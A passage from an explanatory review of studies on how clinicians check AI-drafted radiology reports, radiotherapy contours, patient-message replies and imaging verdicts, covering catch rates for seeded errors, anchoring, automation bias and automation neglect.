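The more experienced readers looked at the radiograph for about as long in all three conditions, so most of the time they saved was on the report. The less experienced readers spent less than a third as long on the radiograph with the prefilled template as with free text, yet their agreement with the experts rose from 0.54 to 0.71. This would be consistent with their relying on an AI that was usually right, in which case they would struggle to notice when it was wrong. The evidence for such reliance is weak, however, because the differences between the empty and prefilled templates were not statistically significant, and readers always used the prefilled template last.

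The template also influenced where readers looked. With either version, they concentrated on the areas the form covered and paid less attention to the tops of the lungs and to structures outside the heart and lungs. In the invented case, the pneumothorax is at the top of the right lung. Unlike the version the hospital uses clinically, the Aachen study's template had no field for a pneumothorax and no space to type one in. A form can therefore contribute to an omission even when the AI fills in every field correctly.

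### Twelve seconds for a normal radiograph

The fastest reports come from Singapore, where Sridharan and colleagues found that the median reporting time for the 415 radiographs classed as normal fell from two minutes to 12 seconds. A quarter of these reports took eight seconds or less. The reduction is approximate because a different system timed the unaided reports and seems to have recorded whole minutes.

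The 12 seconds run from opening the radiograph to finalising the report, so they include looking, deciding and clicking. The AI searches for ten kinds of finding, which leaves little more than a second for each if the radiologist checks them one by one. She also has to look for problems outside the AI's list, such as a bone lesion or a misplaced catheter. These radiologists had 9 to 24 years' experience and could probably recognise an obvious abnormality at a glance. They had also reported the same radiographs at least four weeks earlier. But 12 seconds is too short to search deliberately for each finding that a normal report rules out.

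The researchers suggest that when the AI and the radiologist both think a radiograph is normal, the radiologist may need less convincing before she finalises the report. This is more efficient if the radiograph is normal, but it makes an omission error more likely if the AI has missed something.

The AI also sorted the radiologists' worklist by urgency and treated a pneumothorax as critical. For critical radiographs, the median time from the start of a reporting session to a finished report fell from 563 minutes to 19. Normal ones took 64 minutes. If the AI in the invented case had missed the pneumothorax and reported no other abnormality, it would have classed the radiograph as normal. The patient would then have waited longer for a report, and the radiologist would probably have spent less time on it.

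Sridharan and colleagues compared the AI's findings with the final reports, which agreed fully in 51.1% of cases. Radiologists removed at least one AI finding in 46.7% of cases and added one in 3.1%. The researchers interpret the removals as evidence that radiologists were checking actively. They may well have been, but the study did not measure accuracy, so some of the findings they removed could have been correct.

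The removals are more frequent than they first appear. If the radiographs classed as normal had no AI findings to remove, radiologists removed at least one finding from about three-quarters of the others (492 of 639). Either the AI reported many false findings or the radiologists dismissed many real ones. The small number of additions is equally hard to interpret, because the AI may have missed very little or the radiologists may seldom have looked beyond its list.

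### What the studies measured about errors

Researchers can measure a catch rate by deliberately putting mistakes, called *seeded errors*, into the AI's output. Of the studies in the table, only Acosta's pilot used them. Half of its drafts contained one to three seeded errors, such as false or missed findings.

An experienced radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports. There were 0.27 per report with AI drafts (about 8 errors in 30 reports) and 0.38 with the normal template (about 11 in 29). The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few reports the study could easily have missed a real difference in either direction. More importantly, the researchers did not report how many of the seeded errors the readers corrected, so the 8 or so errors left in the AI-drafted reports could be seeded errors the readers missed, mistakes they made themselves,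 or both.

The simulated drafts were also easier to trust than real ones because, apart from the seeded errors, their findings came from radiologists' own reports. The software highlighted abnormal findings in the draft whether or not they were correct, which may have helped readers check false findings but did not point them to missing ones. Four of the seven authors worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which one of them had co-founded.

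The other studies measured speed, agreement or rated quality, and none gives the share of draft errors that radiologists caught. At Northwestern, Huang and colleagues asked radiologists to grade 800 reports for clinical accuracy on a four-point scale without knowing which had started as AI drafts. The grades did not differ between reports written with and without drafts. This suggests that using drafts caused no large loss of quality, but the study could have missed a smaller one. RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, quotes an estimate by Hong that 15% to 20% of AI-generated reports contain hallucinated or unsupported statements. If 15% of Northwestern's drafts contained an error and radiologists caught 80% of those errors, about 12 of the 400 AI-assisted reports graded would still contain one. The reviewers agreed unanimously on only 61.4% of reports, so a difference of that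 size would be hard to detect.

Huang and colleagues also counted addenda, the corrections that radiologists attach to reports after signing them. They found 16 among the 11,980 reports written without drafts and 17 among the 11,980 written with them. Carey says the addendum rate didn't change in the CT study either. But radiologists write addenda only after someone notices a mistake, so an error kept from the draft would not be counted if nobody noticed it.

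One part of the Northwestern study resembles the invented case. The researchers used the AI's draft reports to flag urgent pneumothoraces among 97,651 radiographs, without showing the alerts to clinicians. Radiologists reported 33 pneumothoraces that met the criteria for an alert, of which the software flagged 24 and missed nine. In eight of those nine, the radiologist described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain, whereas the AI's draft stated that there was no significant pneumothorax.

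The radiologists therefore reported nine pneumothoraces that the software had failed to flag. These cases do not show how often radiologists catch pneumothoraces that the AI misses. Only some of Northwestern's radiologists had access to the drafts, so those who reported these cases may never have seen the AI's mistake. The researchers also identified the pneumothoraces from the radiologists' final reports, so they could not count any that both the AI and the radiologist missed.

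Bai and colleagues also found higher quality ratings with AI drafts, with an average of 4.36 out of 5 for the AI-assisted group and 4.12 for the unassisted group. But their comparison treated the 296 patients as the sample, although each group had only ten radiologists. If the AI-assisted group happened to include better radiologists, part of the difference would have nothing to do with the AI.

In the same patients, radiologists with AI drafts diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of cases and those without in 36.1%, a difference of about 48 patients. The researchers think the drafts made junior radiologists more confident, so that they wrote "bilateral bronchitis" instead of "possible bilateral bronchitis". The extra diagnoses may be pneumonias that the unassisted group missed, or they may be commission errors, in which radiologists adopted a certainty that the image did not justify. An independent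 diagnosis for each patient, for example from a CT scan, would help distinguish the two.

In Hong's study of 756 radiographs, the share of drafts that radiologists approved without changes rose from 54.6% to 60.2% over the study. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* defines acceptability as this kind of approval. Applied Radiology interprets the increase as growing trust, and adds that radiologists accepted 68.9% of drafts for normal radiographs and 52.6% for abnormal ones. Whether the trust was justified depends on which drafts they accepted. If 20% of the drafts contained an error, radiologists could accept 60% unchanged and still correct every error, or they could miss many of the errors while rewording drafts that were already correct.

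In other studies, reviewers rate AI reports before anyone edits them. These ratings give some indication of the AI's error rate, but not of how often radiologists catch its errors. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* describes a Korean study in which thoracic radiologists judged more than 85% of AI reports acceptable. In another chest radiograph study, cited by Huang, Zhu and Ni, reviewers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. They identified missed findings in 18.5% of ratings of AI reports and 17.8% of ratings of radiologists' reports, and false findings in 11.3% and 9.7%, respectively. A report by either AI or a radiologist can therefore read well enough for a reviewer to accept it and still be wrong about the image.

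They reviewed 101 studies of AI-written medical reports and judged none to be at low risk of bias. They rated the certainty of the evidence on both errors and workflow as very low. The time savings in radiology are better supported than that overall rating suggests, because a large study of routine practice and a randomised trial found similar savings. There is no comparable pair of studies for errors.

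### Radiotherapy contours as drafts

AI can also draft the outlines used to plan radiotherapy. Clinicians outline the tumour and nearby organs on each slice of a scan, and planning software uses these outlines to work out where the radiation should go. When AI draws the first version, the clinician adjusts and approves it. As with a drafted report, any part the clinician leaves unchanged becomes part of the final plan.

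The errors clinicians miss in contours should differ from those they miss in text. A contour lies directly on the image, so the clinician can check it without looking back and forth between a report and a scan. But if the AI has left out a small area of tumour, no line draws her attention to it. A contour that is too large exposes healthy tissue to radiation, and one that is too small may leave part of the tumour undertreated.

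Anchoring is a particular concern with contours because the clinician can correct them by any amount. If the AI draws an edge 6 mm too far out and the clinician moves it back 4 mm, she has noticed the error but left a third of it in place. A catch rate that counts each error as either caught or missed would hide this, so a study of contours should also measure the distance that remains. Research on anchoring suggests that edited contours would tend to stay close to the AI's version, but this prediction is not based on measurements of contouring itself.

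Studies also need to measure the time spent editing contours separately, because faster reporting does not imply faster contouring. *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation* covers both tasks. A neuroradiologist with 25 years' experience took 27.9 minutes to report 30 brain scans with AI assistance and 42.9 minutes without it. That time was spent describing the scans, whereas editing a contour requires checking its edge slice by slice.

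## Drafting messages and notes for clinicians to edit

A radiologist editing a draft can check each sentence against the image, but a doctor answering a patient's message may have nothing comparable. Sometimes the answer depends on a fact that is in neither the message nor the medical record, and the doctor has to realise that she should ask for it.

Patients send these messages through a portal, a secure website linked to the hospital's record system. Software reads the message, often with parts of the record, and drafts a reply. The clinician can edit the draft and send it, or write her own.

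### Two-thirds of the errors got through

Biro and colleagues (2025) measured the share of AI errors that clinicians correct, which the imaging studies did not report. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes their simulation, in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

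Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error, according to a summary by epocrates. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed two-thirds of the errors on average. Only one physician corrected all four erroneous drafts. Since four of the 18 drafts were wrong, about 15% of the messages in the simulation went out with an AI error.

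Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. For each of the four errors, at least four others edited the draft without correcting the error, either because they changed something else or because they tried to fix it and failed. A hospital that treated edits as a sign of oversight would have counted those messages as checked.

The researchers suggest that the many good drafts made the physicians less vigilant. That may be part of the explanation, but errors were not rare, since more than a fifth of the drafts contained a serious one. The physicians didn't seem to notice how many errors they were missing. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

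The study had no group answering the same messages without AI. Some physicians writing from scratch might also have mistaken ketoacidosis for a stomach bug or relied on the old vaccination guidance. The results therefore show how often physicians fail to correct a bad draft, but not how many extra errors the drafts caused.

### Editing by hand and editing by instruction

Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, did include unaided writing. Nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways, producing 144 answers with each method. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited some AI drafts directly, and changed other drafts only by typing instructions to the software. Other doctors in the study then rated the answers without knowing which method had produced them.

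| | Written from scratch | Edited directly | Edited by instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts that doctors changed | – | 34 (23.6%) | 51 (35.4%) |
| Average time, all answers | 52.0 s | 27.9 s | 46.4 s |
| Average time, changed drafts only | – | 50.2 s | 85.3 s |
| Average length in characters | 90 | 335 | 352 |
| Answers rated harmful | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Direct editing nearly halved the average time, mostly because doctors left three-quarters of the drafts unchanged. Changing a draft took them about as long as writing an answer from scratch. The averages imply that an unchanged draft took about 21 seconds, so the time saved depended on how often doctors were satisfied with the AI's version.

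Changing a draft by instruction took 85 seconds, much longer than writing an answer. Doctors first had to read the draft and decide what was wrong with it, as they would when editing directly. They then had to describe the change, read the new version and check that the software had followed the instruction. They often had to repeat these steps because the drafts made several points, each needing its own correction. The 51 answers they changed took 134 instructions, and two of the answers took seven each.

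The software also carried out some instructions incorrectly. One doctor asked it to remove the third sentence and it removed the second. A doctor who disagreed with a whole answer could end up typing the correct one into the instruction box, which took more steps than writing it from scratch. Waiting for the software added little time.

Doctors might become faster with practice, since the method was new to them. The comparison is also slightly biased against instructions, because doctors probably changed the drafts for harder questions, and their unaided answers were only a quarter as long. By a rough calculation, if checking a draft takes 25 seconds and changing it by instruction takes another 60, the method saves time only when fewer than about 45% of drafts need changing. Sharma's doctors changed 35%, so they saved a few seconds on average.

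Giving the software instructions had some advantages over editing directly. The software corrected grammar and fitted new sentences into the text, whereas nine of the directly edited answers contained informal wording or mistakes in grammar or punctuation. It also highlighted each change, so doctors could find an unwanted one without comparing two versions from memory. Three doctors did part of the study on their phones, where deleting text by hand was awkward, and all three preferred giving instructions on that device.

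Raters judged the answers from both AI methods more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than the answers written from scratch. They judged answers edited by instruction slightly less harmful than those edited directly, but found no significant difference in accuracy or completeness. Drafts can therefore improve the average reply even when doctors check them imperfectly. The study had no planted errors, so it could not measure how often doctors catch them.

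The doctors' accounts suggest why a catch rate would be hard to define. One said he edited only where he strongly disagreed. He left in a draft's advice that patients could wash their hair after one week, though he would have said two, because it was "not completely wrong". This is anchoring, and quality ratings would probably not reveal it, because another surgeon might consider one week acceptable.

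Whether the change matters depends on which advice about the hair is right. Another doctor pointed out that a hospital would want all its surgeons to give patients the same advice, and drafts do make answers more uniform. But if doctors leave the AI's figure unchanged, the hospital's standard becomes whatever the model happened to write. A hospital that wants uniform advice could choose the figures itself and put them in the model's instructions.

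### Replies that resemble the draft

Drafts also influence what doctors send. In *The Lancet Digital Health*, *The effect of using a large language model* compared replies that radiation oncologists wrote themselves, drafts by GPT-4, and replies that the oncologists produced by editing those drafts. The patients and their messages were invented. The drafts averaged 169 words and the edited replies 160, almost five times the 34-word average of the replies the oncologists wrote themselves.

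Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs*, a summary by the research group, says that manual replies also differed significantly in content from both the drafts and the assisted replies. The group interprets this as evidence of anchoring. A more favourable explanation is that doctors wanted to explain more than they had time to write, and the draft let them. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*, note that the AI's replies provided more education but less direct action. More education is welcome unless it replaces a necessary instruction, such as telling the patient to come in that day.

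Physicians assessing the drafts saw a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments and a risk of death in one, mostly because the draft was wrong about how urgent the situation was. The blood clot and ketoacidosis drafts in Biro's study had the same problem. Such a draft can harm a patient even if every sentence in it is accurate, because it leaves out the advice to go to hospital.

### What happens in real inboxes

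In real inboxes, doctors can usually choose whether to use a draft before they start editing, whereas in a simulation they have to deal with every draft they receive. At the University of California San Diego, for example, a physician could click "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply". She therefore accepts or rejects the draft before she can edit it. This also changes the default, because the AI's text doesn't enter the reply unless she chooses it.

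Clinicians don't use most of the replies that AI drafts for them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) tracked 75 health professionals in New York through the record system's logs from October 2023 to August 2024 and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. Three earlier American studies in the review by Hu and colleagues found overall usage rates of 12%, 17.5% and 20%. In one of them, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

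In New York, usage of the drafts rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital refined its instructions to the model. Physicians preferred shorter drafts and support staff preferred more empathetic ones, so one style is unlikely to suit everyone who shares an inbox.

NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that replies took a median of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without one. Clinicians chose which drafts to use, so part of that difference may reflect easier messages. Even if the draft accounted for all 24 seconds, clinicians saved that time on only about a fifth of drafts, and spending six seconds looking at each rejected draft would cancel the saving. The software also drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that received no response, which gave clinicians more drafts to look at.

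An older trial shows how physicians spend their time when they receive AI drafts. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) report a 2023 study at UC San Diego, one of the first hospital systems to introduce the feature. They randomly assigned 52 volunteers to receive drafts immediately or three weeks later, and used 70 other physicians as an additional comparison group. The study covered 10,679 replies.

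With drafts, reading time rose by 21.8% (uncertainty range 5.2% to 41%). Reading time ran from opening the message to starting a reply, so it included any time spent reading the draft. Reply time fell by 5.9%, but this could easily have been chance. Before the trial, physicians typically took about 26 seconds to read a message and 70 to reply, so drafts added roughly six seconds of reading and saved perhaps four of writing. Replies also became 17.9% longer.

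Two examples in the paper show what the editing involved. One patient had an aching elbow, and the draft suggested that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The physician kept the friendly opening about the patient's knee, then explained that X-rays were unlikely to show much without an injury and that she wanted to examine the elbow first. In another case, the draft included an offer to prescribe a new dose. The physician kept the pleasantries but replaced the offer with concerns about the dose's strength and side effects. She had to write the medical content herself in both cases, so it is unsurprising that she saved little time.

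By default, the system also ended the drafts with a line stating that the named physician had "reviewed and edited" the message. It added this line before anyone had reviewed or edited the draft, so if a physician sent it unchanged, the patient would read a false assurance.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a later study in a Dutch hospital, found greater use but a similar effect on time. Clinicians used the draft as a starting point in 58% of cases. When they kept more than a tenth of a draft, they usually kept most of it and spent less time writing. The extra time they spent reading cancelled out this gain, so total time in the inbox stayed about the same.

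Sharma's doctors saved far more time, but they answered common questions about a single operation and had no patient record to consult. With real messages, clinicians may spend most of their time finding out what is happening to the patient, which a draft does little to shorten. They may still value drafts for other reasons. In one of the American studies that Hu and colleagues review, reply times did not change but scores for workload and exhaustion improved.

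### Which drafts clinicians discard

Low usage would be reassuring if clinicians were discarding the bad drafts. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) examined this at Stanford in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*. They built an AI checker that compares each draft with similar messages clinicians had answered before, and ran it on 132 drafts that clinicians had used and 1,438 they had discarded. The checker found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded draft.

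Clinicians therefore seem to choose better drafts. Used and unused drafts differed most in faults that a quick reading reveals. Used drafts were less likely to leave part of the patient's question unanswered, include another patient's data, greet the patient by the wrong name or lack empathy.

A few errors were slightly more common in the drafts that clinicians used, including failing to direct the patient to more urgent care, leaving out advice on what to do if symptoms worsen, and not considering other diagnoses. Omissions are harder to notice, so clinicians are more likely to use a fluent draft that doesn't mention the emergency department than one with a wrong name.

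This explanation is plausible, but the numbers behind it are small. The largest increase, for failing to direct the patient to more urgent care, was 1.1 percentage points. With 132 used drafts, one or two messages could account for it. The checker is also unreliable at identifying specific kinds of error. When a physician reviewed 100 of the messages, the checker had found only 58% of the specific errors the physician identified, and only 44% of its labels matched the physician's.

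The figures 0.27 and 0.69 describe drafts before anyone edited them. Clinicians may have corrected some of the errors in the 132 drafts they used, so the study does not show how many errors reached patients. Errors clustered, as they did in the note-writing products that Fox and colleagues examined. The 1,025 errors the checker reported came from only 307 of the 1,570 drafts, an average of more than three per affected draft.

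### How much would a clinician have to change?

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (July 2026) announced an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians. It said physicians may take longer to edit AI replies than to write their own, but the study didn't time anyone or have clinicians edit drafts.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI drafts overlapped with replies that clinicians had written. A language model matched the sentences in each pair. The researchers counted draft sentences with no counterpart in the clinician's reply as text she would delete, and reply sentences with no counterpart in the draft as text she would add. They trained models on about 144,000 of the conversations and drew their test messages from the remaining 2,000. The hospital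 did not allow clinicians to use the models for live messages.

The best commercial model in the test was Gemini 2.5 Pro when given instructions describing what clinicians' replies usually contain. About 20% of its text matched the clinician's reply, and its drafts covered about 43% of what the clinician wrote. The paper presents the combined score, 0.26, as a 26% reduction in editing. This assumes deleting a sentence takes as much effort as adding one, but deleting is usually quicker once the clinician has decided to do it.

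A score of 0.26 is low, but one clinician's reply scored only 0.24 when the researchers used it as a draft for another clinician. Much of the apparent editing therefore reflects differences between clinicians that may not matter to the patient. The score also assumes that clinicians keep editing until the draft contains what they would have written. Sharma's doctors wrote short answers on their own but left 76% of the much longer drafts untouched. Clinicians who settle for an adequate draft save time that this method cannot detect, and they may also leave in advice that they would not have given.

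The inference about editing time could still be right for long or unsuitable drafts. Tim Burdick, a family physician and one of the researchers, told Dartmouth that physicians he works with save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guessed that they would need to edit less than 30% of a draft to benefit substantially. The team plans to measure actual editing time.

The paper's more useful finding for safety is that models without special instructions or training asked about symptoms in 2% of their replies, compared with 36% for clinicians, and gave a medical assessment in 89%, compared with 34% for clinicians. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI's draft suggested adjusting her diet. Her physician replaced it with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

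A clinician checking the dietary advice sentence by sentence might find nothing false in it. To improve the reply, she has to set the draft aside and think about the patient. Showing her a list of questions she could ask may be safer than showing her a finished answer. Seegmiller and colleagues similarly suggest that software prompt clinicians with themes to cover instead of drafting the content. Training can also change the drafts' content. Models that the researchers trained on these themes asked about symptoms in 29% of replies.

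*Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) compared Epic's drafts with those of two hospital-managed models, using 51 messages. Clinicians rated the hospital's models higher overall and thought their drafts would need less editing. The ratings differed most on completeness and empathy, and less on correctness. Because the clinicians only estimated the editing effort, a hospital would still need to time clinicians editing real messages before expecting to save hours.

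### Notes and discharge summaries

Ambient software listens to a visit and drafts the note, which the clinician can check against her own memory of the visit. Her memory should be most useful right after the visit and less useful at the end of a long clinic, when she may no longer remember which patient mentioned the penicillin allergy. A transcript would help, but reading all of it could take longer than writing the note.

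A discharge summary condenses a hospital stay, often from records written by many people, and the doctor who signs it may have met the patient only that morning. Her memory is then little help in finding omissions. If doctors caught one-third of the 2.84 omissions per summary found in *OmitEHR*, the same share of errors that Biro's physicians caught in messages, about 1.9 would remain per signed summary. The catch rate comes from a different task, so this estimate illustrates the size of the problem but can't replace measuring errors in signed summaries.

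The AI notes described earlier also contained more claims than clinicians' own notes, so clinicians have more to check and cut. Deletion was the most common edit in Sharma's study, where doctors made 63 deletions, 43 additions and 27 corrections to their drafts. Cutting text makes a note easier to read, but a clinician who is busy removing padding may have less attention left to notice what is missing.

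Errors in notes can also last longer than errors in messages. A patient who receives an odd reply can write back, but a colleague who reads a note months later may have no reason to doubt it. Software may also use the note. Hu and colleagues describe a system whose message drafts drew on the assessment and plan from the patient's last visit. An error left in that plan could reappear in a reply and seem consistent with the record.

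Anyone quoting how much review reduces errors in notes should say who checked the signed version and what they checked it against. A clinician who edits a note and then counts its remaining errors will probably miss the same omissions again. A second clinician who reads only the finished note can spot contradictions but can't know what the patient said. To count the remaining errors, a reviewer has to compare the signed note with a recording or transcript of the visit, or a discharge summary with the full hospital record.

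## Offering imaging findings to accept or reject

In experiments, radiologists and pathologists often accept wrong AI verdicts and reject a good many correct ones, even though a verdict should be easier to check than a discharge summary. A radiologist checking a verdict has one answer to compare with a scan already in front of her, rather than many statements to compare with a long record.

### From flag to report

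The simplest verdict is a yes or no. In the pulmonary embolism study by Goldsmith-Pinkham, when software detected a clot on a CT scan, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and displayed a bright orange alert with a preview of the key slice and a heat map over the suspicious area. If the software detected nothing, the scan kept its place and received a grey marker.

Other products give more detail. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2023), the chest radiograph software outlines each suspected abnormality, labels it with an abbreviation and adds a score. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) tests mammography software that marks suspicious regions and gives a level of suspicion (none, low, medium or high).

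Clinicians can accept or decline a verdict through the reports they write. The radiologists in Singapore clicked to agree or disagree with each finding, but those in the embolism study wrote their reports, and the researchers later extracted the diagnosis from each one and compared it with the AI's prediction. A radiologist who reported no embolism after an alert counted as declining it, whether she had studied the highlighted slice or never looked at it. The typical radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's image for only 32% of alerts, so neither agreement nor disagreement shows that she weighed the AI's evidence.

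### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how radiologists respond to wrong verdicts. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to give 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks, which guides what happens to the patient next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the researchers had supplied but the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the 40 suggestions in the test set that followed, 12 were wrong.

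| | Inexperienced radiologists | Very experienced radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | 79.7% | 82.3% |
| Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong | 19.8% | 45.5% |
| Wrong ratings across all 40 mammograms (calculated) | 38.3% | 28.7% |

The second row shows the catch rate. Inexperienced radiologists corrected about one in five wrong suggestions, and very experienced radiologists corrected just under half. Radiologists with moderate experience fell in between.

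The first row also shows that radiologists in both groups gave a wrong rating about a fifth of the time even when the suggestion was correct. These wrong overrides matter because most suggestions were correct. Accepting every suggestion would have produced 30% wrong ratings; the inexperienced radiologists did worse, and the very experienced ones did only slightly better.

These percentages do not carry over directly to a clinic. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers did not compare the results with reading without AI, so the drop from 79.7% to 19.8% is the difference between correct and wrong suggestions, not a fall from what the radiologists would have achieved alone. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to rate whatever the AI suggested. Radiologists can also reasonably disagree about neighbouring BI-RADS categories, so some of the "wrong" ratings may have been close calls.

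The pattern of errors was artificial too. The software was right 10 times in a row and then wrong on 30% of cases, so its early results were a misleading guide to its accuracy. Radiologists who have used real software for months may know which mistakes it tends to make, which would raise their catch rate. But real software should also be wrong less often, which tends to lower the catch rate. The catch rate in practice could therefore be higher or lower than in the experiment.

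All 12 wrong suggestions showed the reader a category, but software can also mislead by failing to mark a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI gave false-negative suggestions. Readers also looked at the cancer cases less. Some may never have inspected the cancer, and so would have had no evidence against the AI's suggestion. The radiologist in the invented case would be in the same position if she skipped the top of the lung because the panel didn't list the pneumothorax.

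AI can nevertheless improve screening as a whole. Sánchez reviews the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists and analysed 105,934 of them. AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76). These results are compatible with those of Dratsch and colleagues, because screening can improve even when readers miss most of the software's errors, if the software is right often enough. The trial's totals do not measure how many of those errors readers missed.

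Less experienced readers also do not always defer to the AI. In Cîrlig's study, ten residents with 3 to 12 months of experience in breast imaging rated 223 breasts without AI, then reassessed them four weeks later with the AI's output and their own earlier ratings on screen. They changed their BI-RADS category in only 9.7% of 2,230 readings. Among breasts that two experts considered suspicious, the share that residents also rated as suspicious rose from 72.0% without AI to 82.3% with it.

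The residents may have been harder to sway because they had already committed to a rating, a possibility that the section on who goes first discusses. They made few changes, but this does not show that they resisted wrong advice, because the AI may seldom have contradicted them. The study also had no group that reassessed the mammograms without AI, so the residents might have made some of the changes anyway.

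### Five years of embolism alerts

The embolism study examines years of routine work rather than a short experiment. It covers 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists at eight sites, which introduced the software between August 2019 and July 2022. Slightly more than half of the scans date from after the software was introduced.

The two kinds of disagreement between radiologists and the AI were about equally common. In 1.7% of scans the AI reported an embolism and the radiologist did not, and in 1.6% the reverse happened. Radiologists agreed with 84% of positive predictions and 97% of negative ones, but far more predictions were negative, so the lower rate of disagreement with them still produced about as many disagreements.

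The agreement rate for positive predictions was not stable. Radiologists rejected about 30% of them in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. Two very different stories fit this decline. Take 100 alerts:

- **Learning.** Suppose 12 of the alerts are false. At first, radiologists reject those 12 and also 18 alerts for real clots. After seeing how such patients turn out, they reject only the 12 false alerts.
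- **Automation bias.** Suppose instead that 30 of the alerts are false. At first, radiologists reject all 30. Later they stop checking so closely, reject 12 and accept the other 18.

The rejection rate falls from 30% to 12% in both cases. In the first, radiologists end up handling every alert correctly. In the second, 18 patients are diagnosed with a clot they do not have and probably given blood thinners. The researchers could not tell which case had occurred because they had no independent diagnosis for each scan to show which alerts were correct. They also suggest that hospitals' concern about missed diagnoses and liability may have encouraged radiologists to agree with the alerts. The vendor also improved the interface during these years.

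Other results from the study don't settle the matter. Patient mortality stayed about the same after the software was introduced, but most scans involved no disagreement, so even a substantial change in how radiologists handled alerts might not affect mortality. Follow-up scans are more informative. Among the few patients who had another scan within 30 days of a rejected alert, the radiologist and AI both reported an embolism in 31% and both reported none in 65%. Some of the 31% may have had a clot that the radiologist wrongly dismissed the first time, but others may have developed a new one. Doctors are also more likely to rescan patients they are still worried about.

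Individual radiologists' rejection rates also varied widely around the overall rate. At the 95th percentile, radiologists rejected about 65% of alerts in the first year, 30% in the second and about 50% by the fifth. The median rate fell from about 20% to zero.

Many of these radiologists saw very few alerts, so a median rejection rate of zero doesn't necessarily mean that they would accept every alert. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month, which works out at about seven alerts a year. Someone with a 12% chance of rejecting each alert would have about a 41% chance of rejecting none in a year. Small numbers will also have exaggerated the highest rejection rates.

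Experience did not clearly predict how often radiologists agreed with the alerts, although it made a large difference in the mammography experiment. This may be because agreement rates do not measure accuracy. An experienced radiologist could reject more false alerts and fewer true ones than a beginner, and still have the same agreement rate.

The researchers divided radiologists into four groups by how often they moved the cursor over the AI's image, a measure of their attention to its alerts. The least attentive group did so for 8% of alerts and the most attentive for 45%, yet both agreed with 81% of positive predictions. A group in between, at 26%, agreed with 91%. The researchers suggest that the least attentive radiologists bypassed the alerts and relied on their own reading, while the most attentive examined the AI's evidence and found reasons to reject some of its predictions. If so,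 radiologists who ignore the software can reject its predictions as often as those who scrutinise it.

### Giving correct advice too little weight

The wrong overrides in the mammography experiment point to the opposite of automation bias, in which a reader discounts advice she should take. Goldsmith-Pinkham cites an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which 227 radiologists assessed chest radiographs with and without AI predictions. The radiologists stated how probable each finding was instead of accepting or rejecting it, so researchers could measure how far the AI's prediction moved their estimates. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists underweighted the AI's predictions, and called this automation neglect.

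Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 40% chance of an effusion, and the AI's prediction is strong enough evidence to justify raising that to 70%. If she raises it only to 45%, she has given the prediction too little weight. She would still think an effusion is less likely than not, so on an accept-or-reject panel she would reject a finding that she should probably have accepted.

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the data from all 227 radiologists, covering 15 kinds of finding in 324 patients. With AI, their average accuracy rose from 90.09% to 90.61%, or about one fewer error in every 190 assessments. Giving the AI too little weight could explain this small gain, but Martin did not test how much weight the radiologists gave it. They would also have gained little if the AI's output seldom added information they lacked. Since most radiographs lack most of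 the 15 findings, many of the assessments were probably easy even without AI.

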